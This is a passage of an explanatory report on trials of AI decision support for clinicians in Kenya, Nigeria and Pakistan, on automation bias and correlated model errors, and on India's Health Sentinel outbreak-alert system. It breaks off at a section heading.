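The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups. The middle half of consultations ran from 8 to 17 minutes with AI and from 7 to 17 without. AI added at most about a minute, according to the statistical comparison. Of the 826 patients who answered a satisfaction survey, 95% thought their consultation was about the right length, and the median satisfaction score was the same in both groups.

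Running the model cost an average of US$0.04 per patient, or about $16,000 a year for all of Penda's visits. Version 1 cost about half a cent per visit, assuming one request each, whereas version 2 checks the notes repeatedly. The $0.04 covers only the fee for using the model, not the equipment and staff a clinic needs to run the tool.

Spending on antibiotics was $0.15 lower per patient with AI (95% confidence interval $0.04 to $0.25), a saving of almost four times the model fee. The researchers had not planned this comparison. They also compared spending on other types of medicine without correcting for the number of comparisons, which raises the odds of a chance finding. The University of Birmingham attributes the saving to more cost-conscious prescribing, but the researchers offer cheaper antibiotics only as a possible explanation. A health ministry should therefore not yet count on the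 saving to pay for the tool.

### Beyond one private network

All of this evidence comes from Penda's well-equipped urban clinics. A rural public dispensary might gain more, because its staff may make more mistakes that a checker could catch, or less, because a recommendation to test for anaemia is of little use where nobody can run a blood count. The trial cannot show which effect would be larger.

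A more capable model would not by itself get clinicians to follow its advice. The panel considered 92% of GPT-4o's advice on red flags safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed less than a fifth of it. Later models, which the trial did not test, reason better. They might give better advice and raise fewer unnecessary flags, which could persuade clinicians to pay more attention.

*AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* (Naye, Ouellet and colleagues, 2026), a review of 11 studies, also found that AI decision support improved clinicians' work more consistently than patients' health. The studies compared it with usual care or with software that used no AI, and all those with a stated location took place in North America or Europe. The review's search ended in June 2025, before the Penda trial had finished. All four experimental studies had a high risk of bias, and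 the other seven had a serious or critical risk.

Results were best where a flag called for one clear action. In a large US trial, an AI tool read routine heart tracings and alerted clinicians when a patient's heart might be pumping weakly. It suggested they consider an ultrasound scan and sent weekly email reminders if they did nothing. Clinicians with the tool diagnosed more cases. In Norway, a tool that suggested treatments for muscle and joint pain led physiotherapists to use a wider range of treatments, but their patients were in no less pain after 12 weeks. AI Consult is more like the Norwegian tool, because it covers almost any illness and one red flag may call for several changes.

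None of the 11 studies reported how often clinicians agreed with the AI or overrode it, and only two had planned in advance to measure safety, so Penda's 1,000 red flags are unusually informative. Penda's clinicians completely rejected the advice in 23% of cases. That is low compared with the research Naye and colleagues cite on older medication alerts, in which clinicians overrode more than half, and in some cases more than 73%. But the panel measured whether clinicians followed the advice, which is not the same as counting dismissed alerts.

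## AI second opinions for health workers in Kano, Nigeria

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 660 patients enrolled between January and May 2025 at two private outpatient clinics in Kano, a large city in northern Nigeria. Doctors examined every patient before judging the care plans, whereas the doctors who rated Penda's notes never met the patients. The results were less favourable to the AI than Penda's. The Gates Foundation and the World Bank paid for the study, and one of the researchers works for EHA Clinics, which runs both sites.

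### Two plans for every patient

Each patient first saw one of 21 community health extension workers. The worker took a history, examined the patient and entered a provisional diagnosis and treatment plan in the EMR, including any tests to order and what to prescribe if they were positive. The EMR sent this note to an LLM, which returned brief comments, and the worker could then revise the plan. The researchers kept both versions.

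The model's standing instructions listed the tests the clinic could do and called for two or three short pieces of advice. The model was to suggest a malaria test only when nothing else explained a fever, and to mention high blood pressure only if there were signs of severe heart disease. Even so, one sample reply began with a woman's blood pressure of 163/107. The worker had planned to give her naproxen, a painkiller that can raise blood pressure, for a joint problem in her leg. The model advised measuring her blood pressure again and treating it first if it was still high.

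Next, a doctor examined the patient independently, then diagnosed and treated them. That evening or the next day, the doctor rated the worker's two plans without knowing which one had AI help. As part of the rating, the doctor estimated how much healthy life the patient would lose under each plan compared with the doctor's own. In the examples provided with the scale, a child would lose about five hours of healthy life from an unnecessary antibiotic and 11 weeks from untreated malaria without complications.

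Laboratory tests provided a second benchmark. Research staff offered tests for malaria, anaemia and urinary infection to patients with matching symptoms, even if neither the worker nor the doctor had thought of testing them. They limited the anaemia test to adults and the urine test to women and girls aged seven or over. As a third benchmark, academic physicians from Kano with four years of postgraduate training read the notes of 59 patients, with two physicians reading each patient's notes.

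### Popular advice, little improvement

After reading the AI's comments, workers changed the prescriptions for 54% of patients, the diagnosis for 41% and the tests for 33%. In 95% of visits, they said the advice had helped them give better care. They reported an AI error in only 0.5% of visits. In a final survey, however, 10 of the 18 workers who answered the question agreed that the advice had contained errors. Workers had to write an explanation when they reported an error during a visit, which may have discouraged them from reporting.

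The on-site doctors saw much less benefit. Their main ratings cover 450 patients, because the researchers found a labelling fault and discarded the ratings from the first four weeks. The doctors found an error in 64% of the plans written without AI, and the AI's advice lowered that share by 0.9 percentage points. The paper's standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from a four-point reduction to a two-point increase. For about half the patients, the doctors expected the same harm from either plan.

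Before the AI's advice, 38% of the health workers' plans lacked a medicine the doctor thought necessary, and 41% lacked care instructions. The advice reduced these shares slightly, by 2.5 and 2.2 percentage points. But the number of tests that the doctors considered unlikely to be useful rose from 8 to 10 per 100 patients.

The laboratory results are also mixed. This table shows how many patients each plan would have tested. The researchers assumed that patients without matching symptoms did not have the condition, unless a doctor's test showed otherwise.

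| Patients | Worker alone | Worker with AI | Doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 with malaria | 13 | 12 | 9 |
| 560 without malaria | 300 | 278 | 129 |
| 15 with a urinary infection | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 339 without a urinary infection | 25 | 38 | 11 |
| 49 with anaemia | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 400 without anaemia | 37 | 60 | 16 |

With AI, workers ordered fewer malaria tests for people who did not have malaria. Most of the reduction came in the first four weeks, and from 25 February it was too small to be statistically significant. By then the workers' first drafts also included fewer unnecessary malaria tests. The workers may have learned from earlier advice, a benefit that comparing two drafts for the same patient cannot detect, but the mix of workers and patients also changed over time.

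The one malaria case that dropped out of testing was the result of a mix-up. The AI's advice was to confirm that the malaria test was positive before starting treatment, but the worker deleted the test and left the malaria drug in the plan.

The AI's advice led to 24 more anaemia tests, but only one more person with anaemia was tested. Testing 24 of the screened adults at random would probably have found two or three cases. The extra urine tests also found only one more infection, but they might still be worth doing at 50 cents each. The advice did not significantly change how often patients with any of the three conditions would have received the wrong treatment.

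### What the academic physicians saw

The academic physicians were much more positive about the AI-assisted plans. Only their changes in this table are statistically significant.

| Who judged the plans | Plans with an error, without AI | Change with AI (percentage points) | Plans risking long-term harm, without AI | Change with AI (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic physicians, 59 patients | 63% | −15.8 | 20% | −8.4 |
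| On-site doctors, same 59 patients | 93% | −3.6 | 47% | −6.5 |
| On-site doctors, 450 patients | 64% | −0.9 | 9% | −0.9 |

The researchers chose the 59 patients because the on-site doctors had rated the worker's first plan as very harmful or had seen a large difference between the two plans, so these patients were not typical. With so few patients, the doctors' figures also have a wide margin of error. The academic physicians and the on-site doctors were close on long-term harm. They differed most clearly on which plan would do less harm: the academic physicians favoured the AI-assisted plan by 25 points, while the on-site doctors leaned slightly towards the unassisted one.

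### Why they disagreed

When Abaluck and colleagues reviewed the cases by hand, much of the disagreement between the academic physicians and the on-site doctors seemed to come from patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The AI had prompted workers to do more for these patients, and the academics expected larger health gains from that than the on-site doctors did. The academics had more training and may have judged the long-term risk better. The on-site doctors had met the patients, and may have thought that treating blood pressure would not solve the problem that had brought them in, or that the patients would not keep taking the tablets. The study cannot show who was right. The academics valued the blood pressure advice most, yet the instructions had told the model to give advice of that kind only in severe cases.

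A reader also depends on what the worker wrote down. Suppose a woman has a fever and a slight cough, and the worker never asks whether it hurts to urinate. The worker records a chest infection and plans treatment for it. The AI can correct the dose and add advice about when to return, and a reader will see a better plan. But a doctor who asks the missing question may find a urinary infection, in which case both the original and revised plans are wrong. The AI works from the same note as the reader, so it is best at fixing the faults that a reader can see.

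Missing information is probably not the whole explanation in Kano, because the academic physicians also had the on-site doctor's notes and the test results. Someone auditing an ordinary clinic would have only the health worker's record.

To test how much the workers' notes had limited the AI, the researchers replaced each worker's description of the patient with the doctor's, kept the worker's plan, and ran the model again. Its suggestions about laboratory tests moved somewhat closer to the doctor's decisions, but its suggestions about medicines hardly changed. It still made more than one suggestion per patient that would have taken the plan further from the doctor's, so better notes alone would not have fixed the advice.

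The on-site doctors are an imperfect standard too. They judged each plan against their own diagnosis, so a worwho improved on the doctor's care could be rated lower for it. The academics found serious errors in the doctors' care in only two visits, but the doctors would have tested four of the 49 patients with anaemia. *Comparing the use of direct observation, standardized patients and exit interviews*, a review of ways to assess consultations in low- and middle-income countries, found that no method was best in every setting.

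### Workers barely filtered the advice

The researchers told the workers that the AI could be wrong and that they should adopt only advice they agreed with. To see how well this worked, they used a later model, GPT-5, to sort the recommendations. The AI suggested an average of 3.8 changes per patient. Of these, 53% would have moved the plan closer to the doctor's, 35% would have moved it further away, and the rest had no clear effect.

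Workers followed 37% of the suggestions that brought the plan closer to the doctor's and 34% of those that took it further away. Matching the doctor is only a rough measure of good advice, and GPT-5 may have misclassified some suggestions. Still, the gap is so small that the workers' review probably gave patients little protection from bad advice.

### Checking AI by reading records

A clinic that audited its AI tool as the academic physicians did could conclude that the tool was working well, while a doctor examining the same patients saw little change. Records have other weaknesses. *Validation of a New Method for Testing Provider Clinical Quality* cites evidence that in developing countries, reviews of medical records agree poorly with how clinicians treat actors posing as patients. *Impact of Unannounced Standardized Patient Audit and Feedback* cites research with such actors in which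 nearly a third of the recorded examination steps had never taken place.

A clinic can still use records to check, for example, whether a dose is right or whether the worker ordered a malaria test before prescribing a malaria drug. But it needs information from outside the note to find out whether the diagnosis was right and to learn about cases that both the worker and the AI missed. A visiting supervisor could see a few patients again right after the worker does. The clinic could also offer a cheap test to a random sample of patients with relevant symptoms, whether or not the worker's plan includes it, as the Kano researchers did on a larger scale.

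The order in which reviewers read the plans also affects their judgments. In Kano, doctors were 7 points less likely to judge the plan they read first as the less harmful one, while the AI's advice made a difference of only about 3 points. The labelling fault in the first four weeks put the unassisted plan first every time, which would have made the AI's advice look better than it was. An auditor who reads each worker's draft and then the revised version would introduce the same bias.

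Reviewers should also not know which plan had AI help. The Kano doctors tended to prefer the plan they believed was AI-assisted, and when they guessed, they were right 58% of the time. Accounting for these guesses did not change the overall result.

### An old model and a small study

The most serious objection to the study is that its model is old. According to the trial's registration, *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?* (Abaluck, 2025), the clinics used a September 2024 version of OpenAI's o1-mini. Much stronger models have come out since. The model gave a good deal of unhelpful advice even when it had the doctor's own observations. A better model might well give less, so the study is weak evidence about what a current model could achieve. The model's age matters less for the contrast between reading notes and seeing patients, because a stronger model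 would still lack information that nobody asked for or wrote down.

The researchers deliberately did not train the model on local data. In slides for a talk with the same title as the registration, Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues (2025) explain that they wanted to test an LLM "out of the box" because many clinics have no data to train one on. They did adapt its instructions, which included local treatment rules and the clinic's list of tests and were revised through extensive piloting. But Kano lacked Penda's months of adjustment in daily use and its coaching of staff, so the result applies best to a clinic that installs a tool without either.

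Each patient had two plans, so differences between patients could not distort the comparison. The 450 pairs were enough to suggest that the AI does not greatly reduce errors, but too few to show whether it prevents rare, severe harm. The share of plans in the most harmful category fell from 2.9% to about 2%, a difference of roughly four patients that could be due to chance. With only 15 cases each of malaria and urinary infection, the study also could not have detected a modest improvement in finding them.

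The setting was also unusual. Sautmann and colleagues note that the study took place outside the malaria season, that EHA's workers are better trained than average, and that the workers knew nobody would carry out their plans. They faced no pressure from patients who wanted a particular drug. They also saw patients they would not normally manage alone, and said they would have referred 77% of them to a doctor.

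In the World Bank's version of the paper, Abaluck and colleagues conclude that LLM support for frontline workers is "not yet a public health priority" in low- and middle-income countries. That conclusion is fair for the tool they tested, but two clinics and a 2024 model are a narrow basis for judging all such tools.

### A doctor for every patient

Bad advice from the AI could change a worker's plan, so as a safeguard, workers in the study did not give patients a diagnosis, order tests or provide treatment. The doctor did all of this after a separate consultation in which the patient described the problem again. The doctor later checked the results of the extra tests and marked patients who needed follow-up.

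An ordinary primary health centre cannot have a doctor examine every patient. A survey of 50 such centres in five Nigerian states, *Capacity and site readiness for hypertension control program implementation in Nigeria*, reports a "notable absence" of full-time doctors. According to *The hidden toll of colleague absenteeism*, community health extension workers often go beyond their official role and sometimes run a facility alone when better-trained staff are away. A clinic with a doctor free to see every patient would have little need for AI to advise its health workers.

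The doctor may also do more for patients than the software. *When a Doctor Falls from the Sky* (Okeke, 2023) reports a Nigerian experiment that compared communities whose health centre received an extra doctor, an extra mid-level worker or nobody. Deaths fell where a doctor arrived but not where a mid-level worker did. The American Economic Association puts the reduction in deaths during the first week of life at 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points.

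Clinics could save doctors' time by calling one only when the AI's advice leads the worker to change a prescription. In Kano, this rule would still have required a doctor for more than half the patients, and it would have missed every case in which the first plan was wrong and the AI did not prompt a change. EHA's community clinic has a doctor available remotely at all times, which is more realistic than having one in the building. But a remote doctor who reads only the worker's note knows no more about the patient than any other reader of it, so the doctor should also speak to the patient.

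## Whether doctors catch wrong AI advice: two experiments in Pakistan

Health workers in Kano followed unhelpful suggestions almost as often as helpful ones, but the researchers could only estimate which suggestions were wrong. A team led from the Lahore University of Management Sciences avoided this problem by inserting errors itself. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes the team's trial, which ran from June to August 2025. In it, 44 doctors from several Pakistani institutions had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients from written descriptions. All had taken a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to question them and how to judge their answers. For each case, they could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o as well as their usual reference sources. Half the doctors received unaltered recommendations, while the other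 half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which advice each doctor had received. According to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), doctors earned points for listing plausible diagnoses, citing findings for and against each one, choosing the most likely diagnosis and proposing next steps.

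| Measure | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These are averages over the six cases, and in three of them both groups had the same unaltered advice. If the planted errors lowered scores only in the other three, the reasoning score in those cases fell by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on doctors who read a wrong recommendation was probably larger.

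The trial had no group working without AI, so the gap reflects both the effect of being misled by flawed advice and the loss of good advice that helped the other doctors. In an earlier Pakistani trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, doctors scored 71.4% with an LLM and 42.6% without one. Some doctors given the planted errors may therefore have done no worse than they would have alone.

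Some doctors would also have made the same mistake without the AI's advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured how often this happens. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The software produced suggestions every time but displayed them in only some consultations. When the software was wrong, doctors who could see its suggestions gave a matching wrong diagnosis in 55.8% of consultations, compared with 38.8% for doctors who could not. The difference was not statistically significant, and the rate among doctors who could not see the suggestions suggests that much of the apparent obedience to the AI was ordinary error. Seeing the suggestions also raised the share of consultations in which the doctor's top three diagnoses included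 the right one, from 62.3% to 74.6%. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the software.

In the Pakistani trial, bad advice still misled doctors who had received 20 hours of training. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that this does not show training is useless, because every doctor in the trial had taken the course. Sánchez also describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert. A clinic that replaced its software with a telephone line to a senior doctor would still need its staff to question the advice.

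### A traffic light for each recommendation

In a follow-up trial published in June 2026, Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested a way to focus doctors' suspicion on faulty advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports on 72 doctors with AI training who judged six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. This time, the advice to both groups contained planted errors in three cases. One group saw only the advice, while the other also saw a two-part prompt.

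The first part stated ChatGPT's accuracy on a medical benchmark, a standard set of test questions, to remind doctors that it makes mistakes. The second part gave each recommendation a numerical score and a colour. According to the trial's entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, three LLMs (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average determined the colour. Red meant that the average was below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange that it was above that but below 100%, and green that all three models reported 100% confidence.

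Suppose the benchmark figure is 80%. Ratings of 90, 85 and 40 average 72, so the recommendation turns red. Ratings of 95, 95 and 60 average 83, so it turns orange, even though one model's rating was well below the benchmark. Using the lowest rating would expose such disagreements, but it would also turn more of the sound advice red.

Doctors who saw the prompt scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). They saw the benchmark figure and the colours together, so the trial cannot show whether the figure, the colours or the combination raised their scores. The interval also includes benefits too small to matter.

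Much of the harm from the planted errors probably remained. The follow-up had no group with error-free advice, so it could not directly measure how much the errors still lowered the doctors' scores. If the errors would have lowered scores by about 14 points without the prompt, as in the first trial, the prompt recovered roughly half of that loss. This estimate is rough because the two experiments involved different doctors and different ChatGPT models.

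The overall score also doesn't show whether doctors became more likely to reject correct advice. The average gain would be close to 7.6 points if scores rose by 15 points on the flawed cases and stayed the same on the sound ones, or if they rose by 20 on the flawed cases and fell by 5 on the sound ones. In a clinic, far less than half of the advice should be wrong. If 8% were wrong, about the share of early replies in Nairobi that contained potentially harmful advice, the first pattern would raise the average score by about one point and the second would lower it by three. A clinic therefore needs separate results for right and wrong advice before it adopts such a signal.

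### When the checking models share the error

Using other models to check a recommendation works best when they make different mistakes. If three models each miss one bad recommendation in five, and their errors are independent, only one in 125 will get past all three. If they all miss the same ones, one in five still will.

Existing models fall somewhere between these extremes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same errors, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), when models answered a legal question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model had the right answer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found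 a similar pattern in forecasting, with an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Law and forecasting are not medicine, but these results give little reason to treat the answers of three models like the opinions of three independent doctors.

In the follow-up trial, one of the three checking models was GPT-5.1, which had also generated the advice. This probably mattered little because the researchers had introduced the errors deliberately, and a model can often detect errors it would not have made itself. In a clinic, GPT-5.1 would be rating its own mistakes, and the other two models might have learned the same errors from similar training text. The trial was therefore an easier test of the checking models than everyday use would be.

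Models are especially likely to share an error when they all lack the same fact. For example, other models might repeat the Nairobi tool's mistake about oxygen levels unless their instructions mentioned the city's altitude. They also couldn't supply the answer to a question that the health worker never asked the patient, though a laboratory test or a second conversation with the patient might.

Maximin Lange, a researcher at King's College London, warns in Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026) that using AI to check AI means "cross-checking hallucinations rather than catching them". The 7.6-point gain suggests he is too pessimistic, at least about errors the checking models do not share. But a green light from three models is weaker evidence than it looks, and could discourage a doctor from doing a check that would have found the problem.

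### Following bad advice and ignoring good advice

Doctors in Pakistan accepted ChatGPT's advice too readily, whereas clinicians in Nairobi fully followed only about a fifth of the red flags. Part of the explanation is that accepting advice saved the Pakistani doctors work, because they had to produce a diagnosis and ChatGPT offered one ready-made. In Nairobi, the clinician had usually written a diagnosis or prescription by the time the flag appeared, so following it meant the extra work of changing the plan and perhaps explaining to the patient why they now needed a test.

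In an experiment with 2,784 participants described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people were also less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work.

When the doctor answers first, the doctor's answer also seems to influence the AI's. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), a trial with 70 US doctors, compared showing doctors an LLM's analysis before and after they gave their own answer. Overall scores were similar, at 85% and 82% respectively, and both were better than the 75% that doctors achieved with conventional resources. In a sample of cases, the AI's list of diagnoses included all of the doctor's 48% of the time when the doctor answered first, compared with 3% when the AI did.

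*Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research showing that people rely less on wrong advice if they must decide before they see it. But tools like those in Nairobi and Kano read the clinician's plan before commenting on it, and a model that has read the plan may simply endorse it. A tool could avoid this by analysing the history and examination before it receives the clinician's diagnosis, then showing its analysis afterwards. Deciding first also has a drawback. Doctors in the US trial who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, presumably because the analysis was usually good.

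The same group of clinicians can also accept too much bad advice and too little good advice, as Kano's health workers did. In the earlier Pakistani trial, the LLM alone scored 11.5 points higher than doctors who had access to it, so the doctors must have missed some of what it could offer, either by asking poor questions or by rejecting good answers. These clinicians lacked a reliable way to tell good advice from bad. If a manager responds to frequent overrides by demanding more compliance, clinicians may accept more bad advice as well as more good advice.

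Experience may also affect how clinicians respond to AI advice, so the same clinic might have a senior clinician who dismisses useful warnings and a new recruit who follows poor ones. According to a summary by the medical reference service epocrates, reluctance to follow algorithms is strongest among experts. In a mammography experiment that Sánchez describes, wrong suggestions reduced the share of scans that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly from 79.7% to 19.8%. Among the most experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

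### Written cases and crowded clinics

Written cases are the right way to test whether wrong advice changes doctors' decisions. Researchers can include a deliberate error without endangering anyone, give every doctor the same case and mark the answers against a known diagnosis. Written cases cannot show how often wrong advice changes decisions in a clinic, or how many patients it would harm.

The time pressure in the experiments was fairly realistic. Doctors had 75 minutes for six cases, or 12.5 minutes each, which is close to the median consultation in Nairobi but more than twice the average in Mozambique. However, the Pakistani doctors did not have to spend that time examining a patient, calming a child or finding a working thermometer. The written cases in the follow-up already contained the history, examination findings and initial laboratory results. Doctors could use these facts to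 challenge the AI, but a dispensary without a laboratory would not have many of them. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer to AI more when its advice is harder to check. On the other hand, a clinician with a patient in the room may notice something missing from a written case that shows the AI is wrong.

According to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, earlier findings are inconsistent on whether time pressure makes people accept more bad advice. A rushed clinician might accept a recommendation without thinking, or never open it. The frequency of errors also matters, because doctors may become suspicious if they meet a mistake in every second case and less watchful after months of good advice. The experiments tested qualified doctors with AI training, while many primary health centres rely on nurses and clinical officers, who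 may have had neither a doctor's education nor training in AI.

The planted errors tested whether doctors would follow a wrong recommendation, but not whether they would overlook a danger the AI had failed to mention. In a small study of ten British breast-screening readers, also described by Sánchez, the readers' median detection rate for cancers the AI missed was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they had the AI. A green tick on a clinic's screen could similarly make clinicians more likely to overlook a problem the AI had missed.

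### Losing skills

Long reliance on AI might also leave clinicians less able to work without it. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews. It covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres who use a camera to look for bowel growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations without AI, they found such growths in 28.4% of patients during the three months before AI became part of routine work, and in 22.4% during the three months after. But the study did not randomly assign doctors or patients, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the fall. It also does not show whether the loss would last.

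Learning with AI may have the opposite effect. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with such software later did better on measures of examination quality, though the study followed only six doctors. At Penda, clinicians' first entries received fewer red results over time, which also looks more like learning than decline.

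None of this evidence shows how years of using an AI checker affect a clinical officer's diagnostic skill. This matters most where power cuts or network failures regularly force staff to work without the tool. Sánchez proposes auditing how well clinicians perform unaided. Written cases would suit these audits because staff could work through a few each year with the AI switched off, without depriving real patients of its warnings.

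## AI outbreak alerts in India and who verifies them

India's AI tool for spotting outbreaks scans news articles, not patients' records, and clinicians don't see its output during a consultation. Its alerts go to state health officials and to the district surveillance officer, who investigates possible outbreaks there.

The tool supplements an older system, indicator-based surveillance, in which clinics report symptoms, diagnoses and test results every day. Event-based surveillance means searching news, rumours and other public sources for signs of illness. Clinic reports are usually more reliable, but they can arrive late and leave out people who never visit a public clinic. News can be faster, but it contains a lot of repetition and error.

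### What clinics send up

Both streams feed into the Integrated Health Information Platform (IHIP), the government's online system for disease reporting. For *Informational challenges of dengue surveillance and response*, Sanap, Sahay and colleagues (2026) interviewed 57 health workers and officials in two districts of western India where dengue is common. They describe three forms that are filled in daily. A village health worker uses a phone app to report people with symptoms such as fever. At the primary health centre, a pharmacist enters the doctor's provisional diagnoses and a laboratory technician enters test results.

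IHIP raises an automatic alert when cases of a disease pass a threshold, which each district should set from its previous three to five years of data. Anyone at a health facility except the laboratory user can also report an unusual event, according to a manual from the government's Integrated Disease Surveillance Programme (IDSP).

Alert thresholds do not require AI. Zambia's public health institute, ZNPHI, uses a tool that raises an alert when cases double over two consecutive weeks or grow one and a half times over three. It had produced 546 alerts in 26 districts by November 2025. A staff member there says the thresholds "aren't foolproof" but get officers to look closely at their data.

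In the two Indian districts, nobody did the threshold analysis specified in the training manual. Officials instead used a fixed rule from the separate dengue programme and declared an outbreak when a village had five confirmed cases or one death. Staff used the event alert inconsistently, and only after the district surveillance officer had confirmed an outbreak, so it gave no early warning.

### From 375,000 articles to a few alerts

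The National Centre for Disease Control (NCDC) in Delhi set up a Media Scanning and Verification Cell in 2008. According to the Indian nonprofit Wadhwani AI, the cell's staff used to read about 20 English and Hindi newspapers a day, along with links from Google Alerts. In April 2022 the cell adopted its current software, Health Sentinel, which Wadhwani AI built. *Health Sentinel* (Pant, Grandhe and colleagues, 2025), a paper by staff of Wadhwani AI and the NCDC, describes how the software works.

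Health Sentinel processes about 375,000 articles a day in English and 12 Indian languages. It collects them from a public archive of web pages, Google Alerts and programs that visit particular local news sites. It keeps only each article's headline and short description, because the body of a web page is hard to separate from advertisements. It therefore misses details that appear only in the body, such as the name of a village.

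The software then removes old articles, articles from foreign news sites and articles in unsupported languages. About 87% of what remains has nothing to do with a health event, so a classifier (a model trained to sort text) discards articles on politics, crime and general health advice. In tests, it kept about 96% of the relevant articles. However, the developers made the data for the Indian languages by translating English articles, so the classifier may do worse on articles originally written in Tamil or Assamese.

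Next, the software translates the articles into English and drops any that do not mention both a disease and a place in India. An LLM then extracts the disease, the place, the number of people, whether they were ill or had died, and whether the figure is new or cumulative. One headline about a mystery illness in the city of Eluru said that one person had died and "347 Falls Ill". An earlier version of the software, without an LLM, recorded 347 deaths from a disease called "Falls". GPT-4o mini, the best of the LLMs tested, correctly extracted 347 cases and one death.

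Even GPT-4o mini got every detail right only about 60% of the time, but it found at least one event in 92% of the articles that contained any. The second figure matters more because an analyst who opens an article can correct a wrong number, but will never see an article that the software has dropped. Several outlets usually cover a large outbreak, but a small one may appear in only one local paper, so dropping a single article could hide it.

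The software then matches the disease to a standard list of 122 diseases and the place to a state, district and sub-district. LLMs sometimes invented the district, so the system runs the model several times and accepts the answer only if it is the same each time. This catches random mistakes but not mistakes the model makes every time.

Finally, the software groups reports of the same event. It does this separately for each day, so a story that runs for three days can appear as three events. About 150 events a day remain, or one for every 2,500 articles.

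Analysts at the NCDC review these events and discard nearly all of them. By mid-2025 Health Sentinel had found more than 95,000 events, and the analysts had shortlisted about 3,500, or 4%. Pant and colleagues explain that analysts reject duplicates, real outbreaks of common diseases in their expected season, and diseases that are always present in the area. For example, a dengue outbreak during the monsoon may be real and serious, but the district already expects it.

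Counts of alerts issued are higher. India's health ministry reported over 4,500 between April 2022 and March 2025 in *Measures taken by the government to use AI*. Krishna (2025), in *NCDC’s AI tool helped issue over 5,000 alerts*, cites Wadhwani AI's figure of more than 5,000 by April 2025. One event may lead to several alerts, but neither source explains the difference. By any of these counts, people discard about 19 in every 20 events that the software finds.

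### What the district officer receives

IDSP's *Spike in malaria, dengue, gastroenteritis, cholera cases in Ahmedabad, Gujarat* (2022) is an example of the alerts that reach the district office. It dates from April 2022, the month Health Sentinel came into use, and summarises a newspaper article from the same day, with the warning "subject to verification". It reports 205 cases of gastroenteritis in the city in the first nine days of April, compared with 110 in all of April 2021. Dengue cases had already matched the previous April's total of five, although the city was taking less than half as many samples per day.

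These figures may exaggerate the rise, because April 2021 was the height of India's second Covid wave, when many people avoided clinics. The alert names no neighbourhood or clinic. The newspaper had taken its numbers from the city's health report, so the information had passed from one government office to another through the press.

The district surveillance officer has to verify the alert and send a rapid response team if it points to an outbreak. The team confirms the diagnosis, defines who counts as a case, searches for more patients, looks for the source and starts control measures (Kaviprawin, Raju and colleagues, 2025, *Zoonotic disease outbreaks reported under India's Integrated Disease Surveillance Programme, 2018–2023*). IHIP shows event alerts to health centre, district, state and national staff at the same time, so each may assume someone else is dealing with them.

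Many alerts do not lead to an outbreak. *Media scanning and verification system as a supplemental tool*, an evaluation of the NCDC's cell before it used AI, found that local officials verified 73.7% of alerts as real events but considered only 10.9% to be outbreaks. Pant and colleagues do not report equivalent figures for Health Sentinel, so it is impossible to say whether the AI has made the alerts more accurate.

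### What this asks of a rural clinic

The first demand on staff is to enter cases on time. In the districts Sanap and colleagues studied, staff saw patients in the morning, then entered data and did laboratory work in the afternoon. Some facilities had more than 100 or 200 outpatients a day. Every afternoon the district's data manager sent a WhatsApp message listing who had not reported. The reporting targets were 92% for the symptom form, 90% for the laboratory form and 80% for the diagnosis form.

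A clinic can meet these targets without reporting most of its patients. The platform's "quality score" only measures whether a clinic reported at least one case that month. Pharmacists said they did not enter every patient with symptoms, and one said doing so would require extra staff.

The clinic must also answer the district officer's questions, such as when each patient fell ill and where they live. Staff may find the answers more easily in the paper register than in IHIP. Supervisors also mostly check the paper registers, so staff keep both paper and IHIP records.

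Health workers also need to look harder for a disease that has been reported nearby. Village health workers normally test people with fever for malaria and stop there if the result is negative. They take blood for dengue only when they notice two to five fevers close together. A warning about dengue in the next village would justify testing sooner, but the clinic may have no rapid tests, and a health worker often has to carry the samples to a distant hospital. Neighbouring clinics sometimes save up samples for a shared weekly trip, and this delay could cancel out much of the time gained from an early alert.

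### When the clinic and the news agree or conflict

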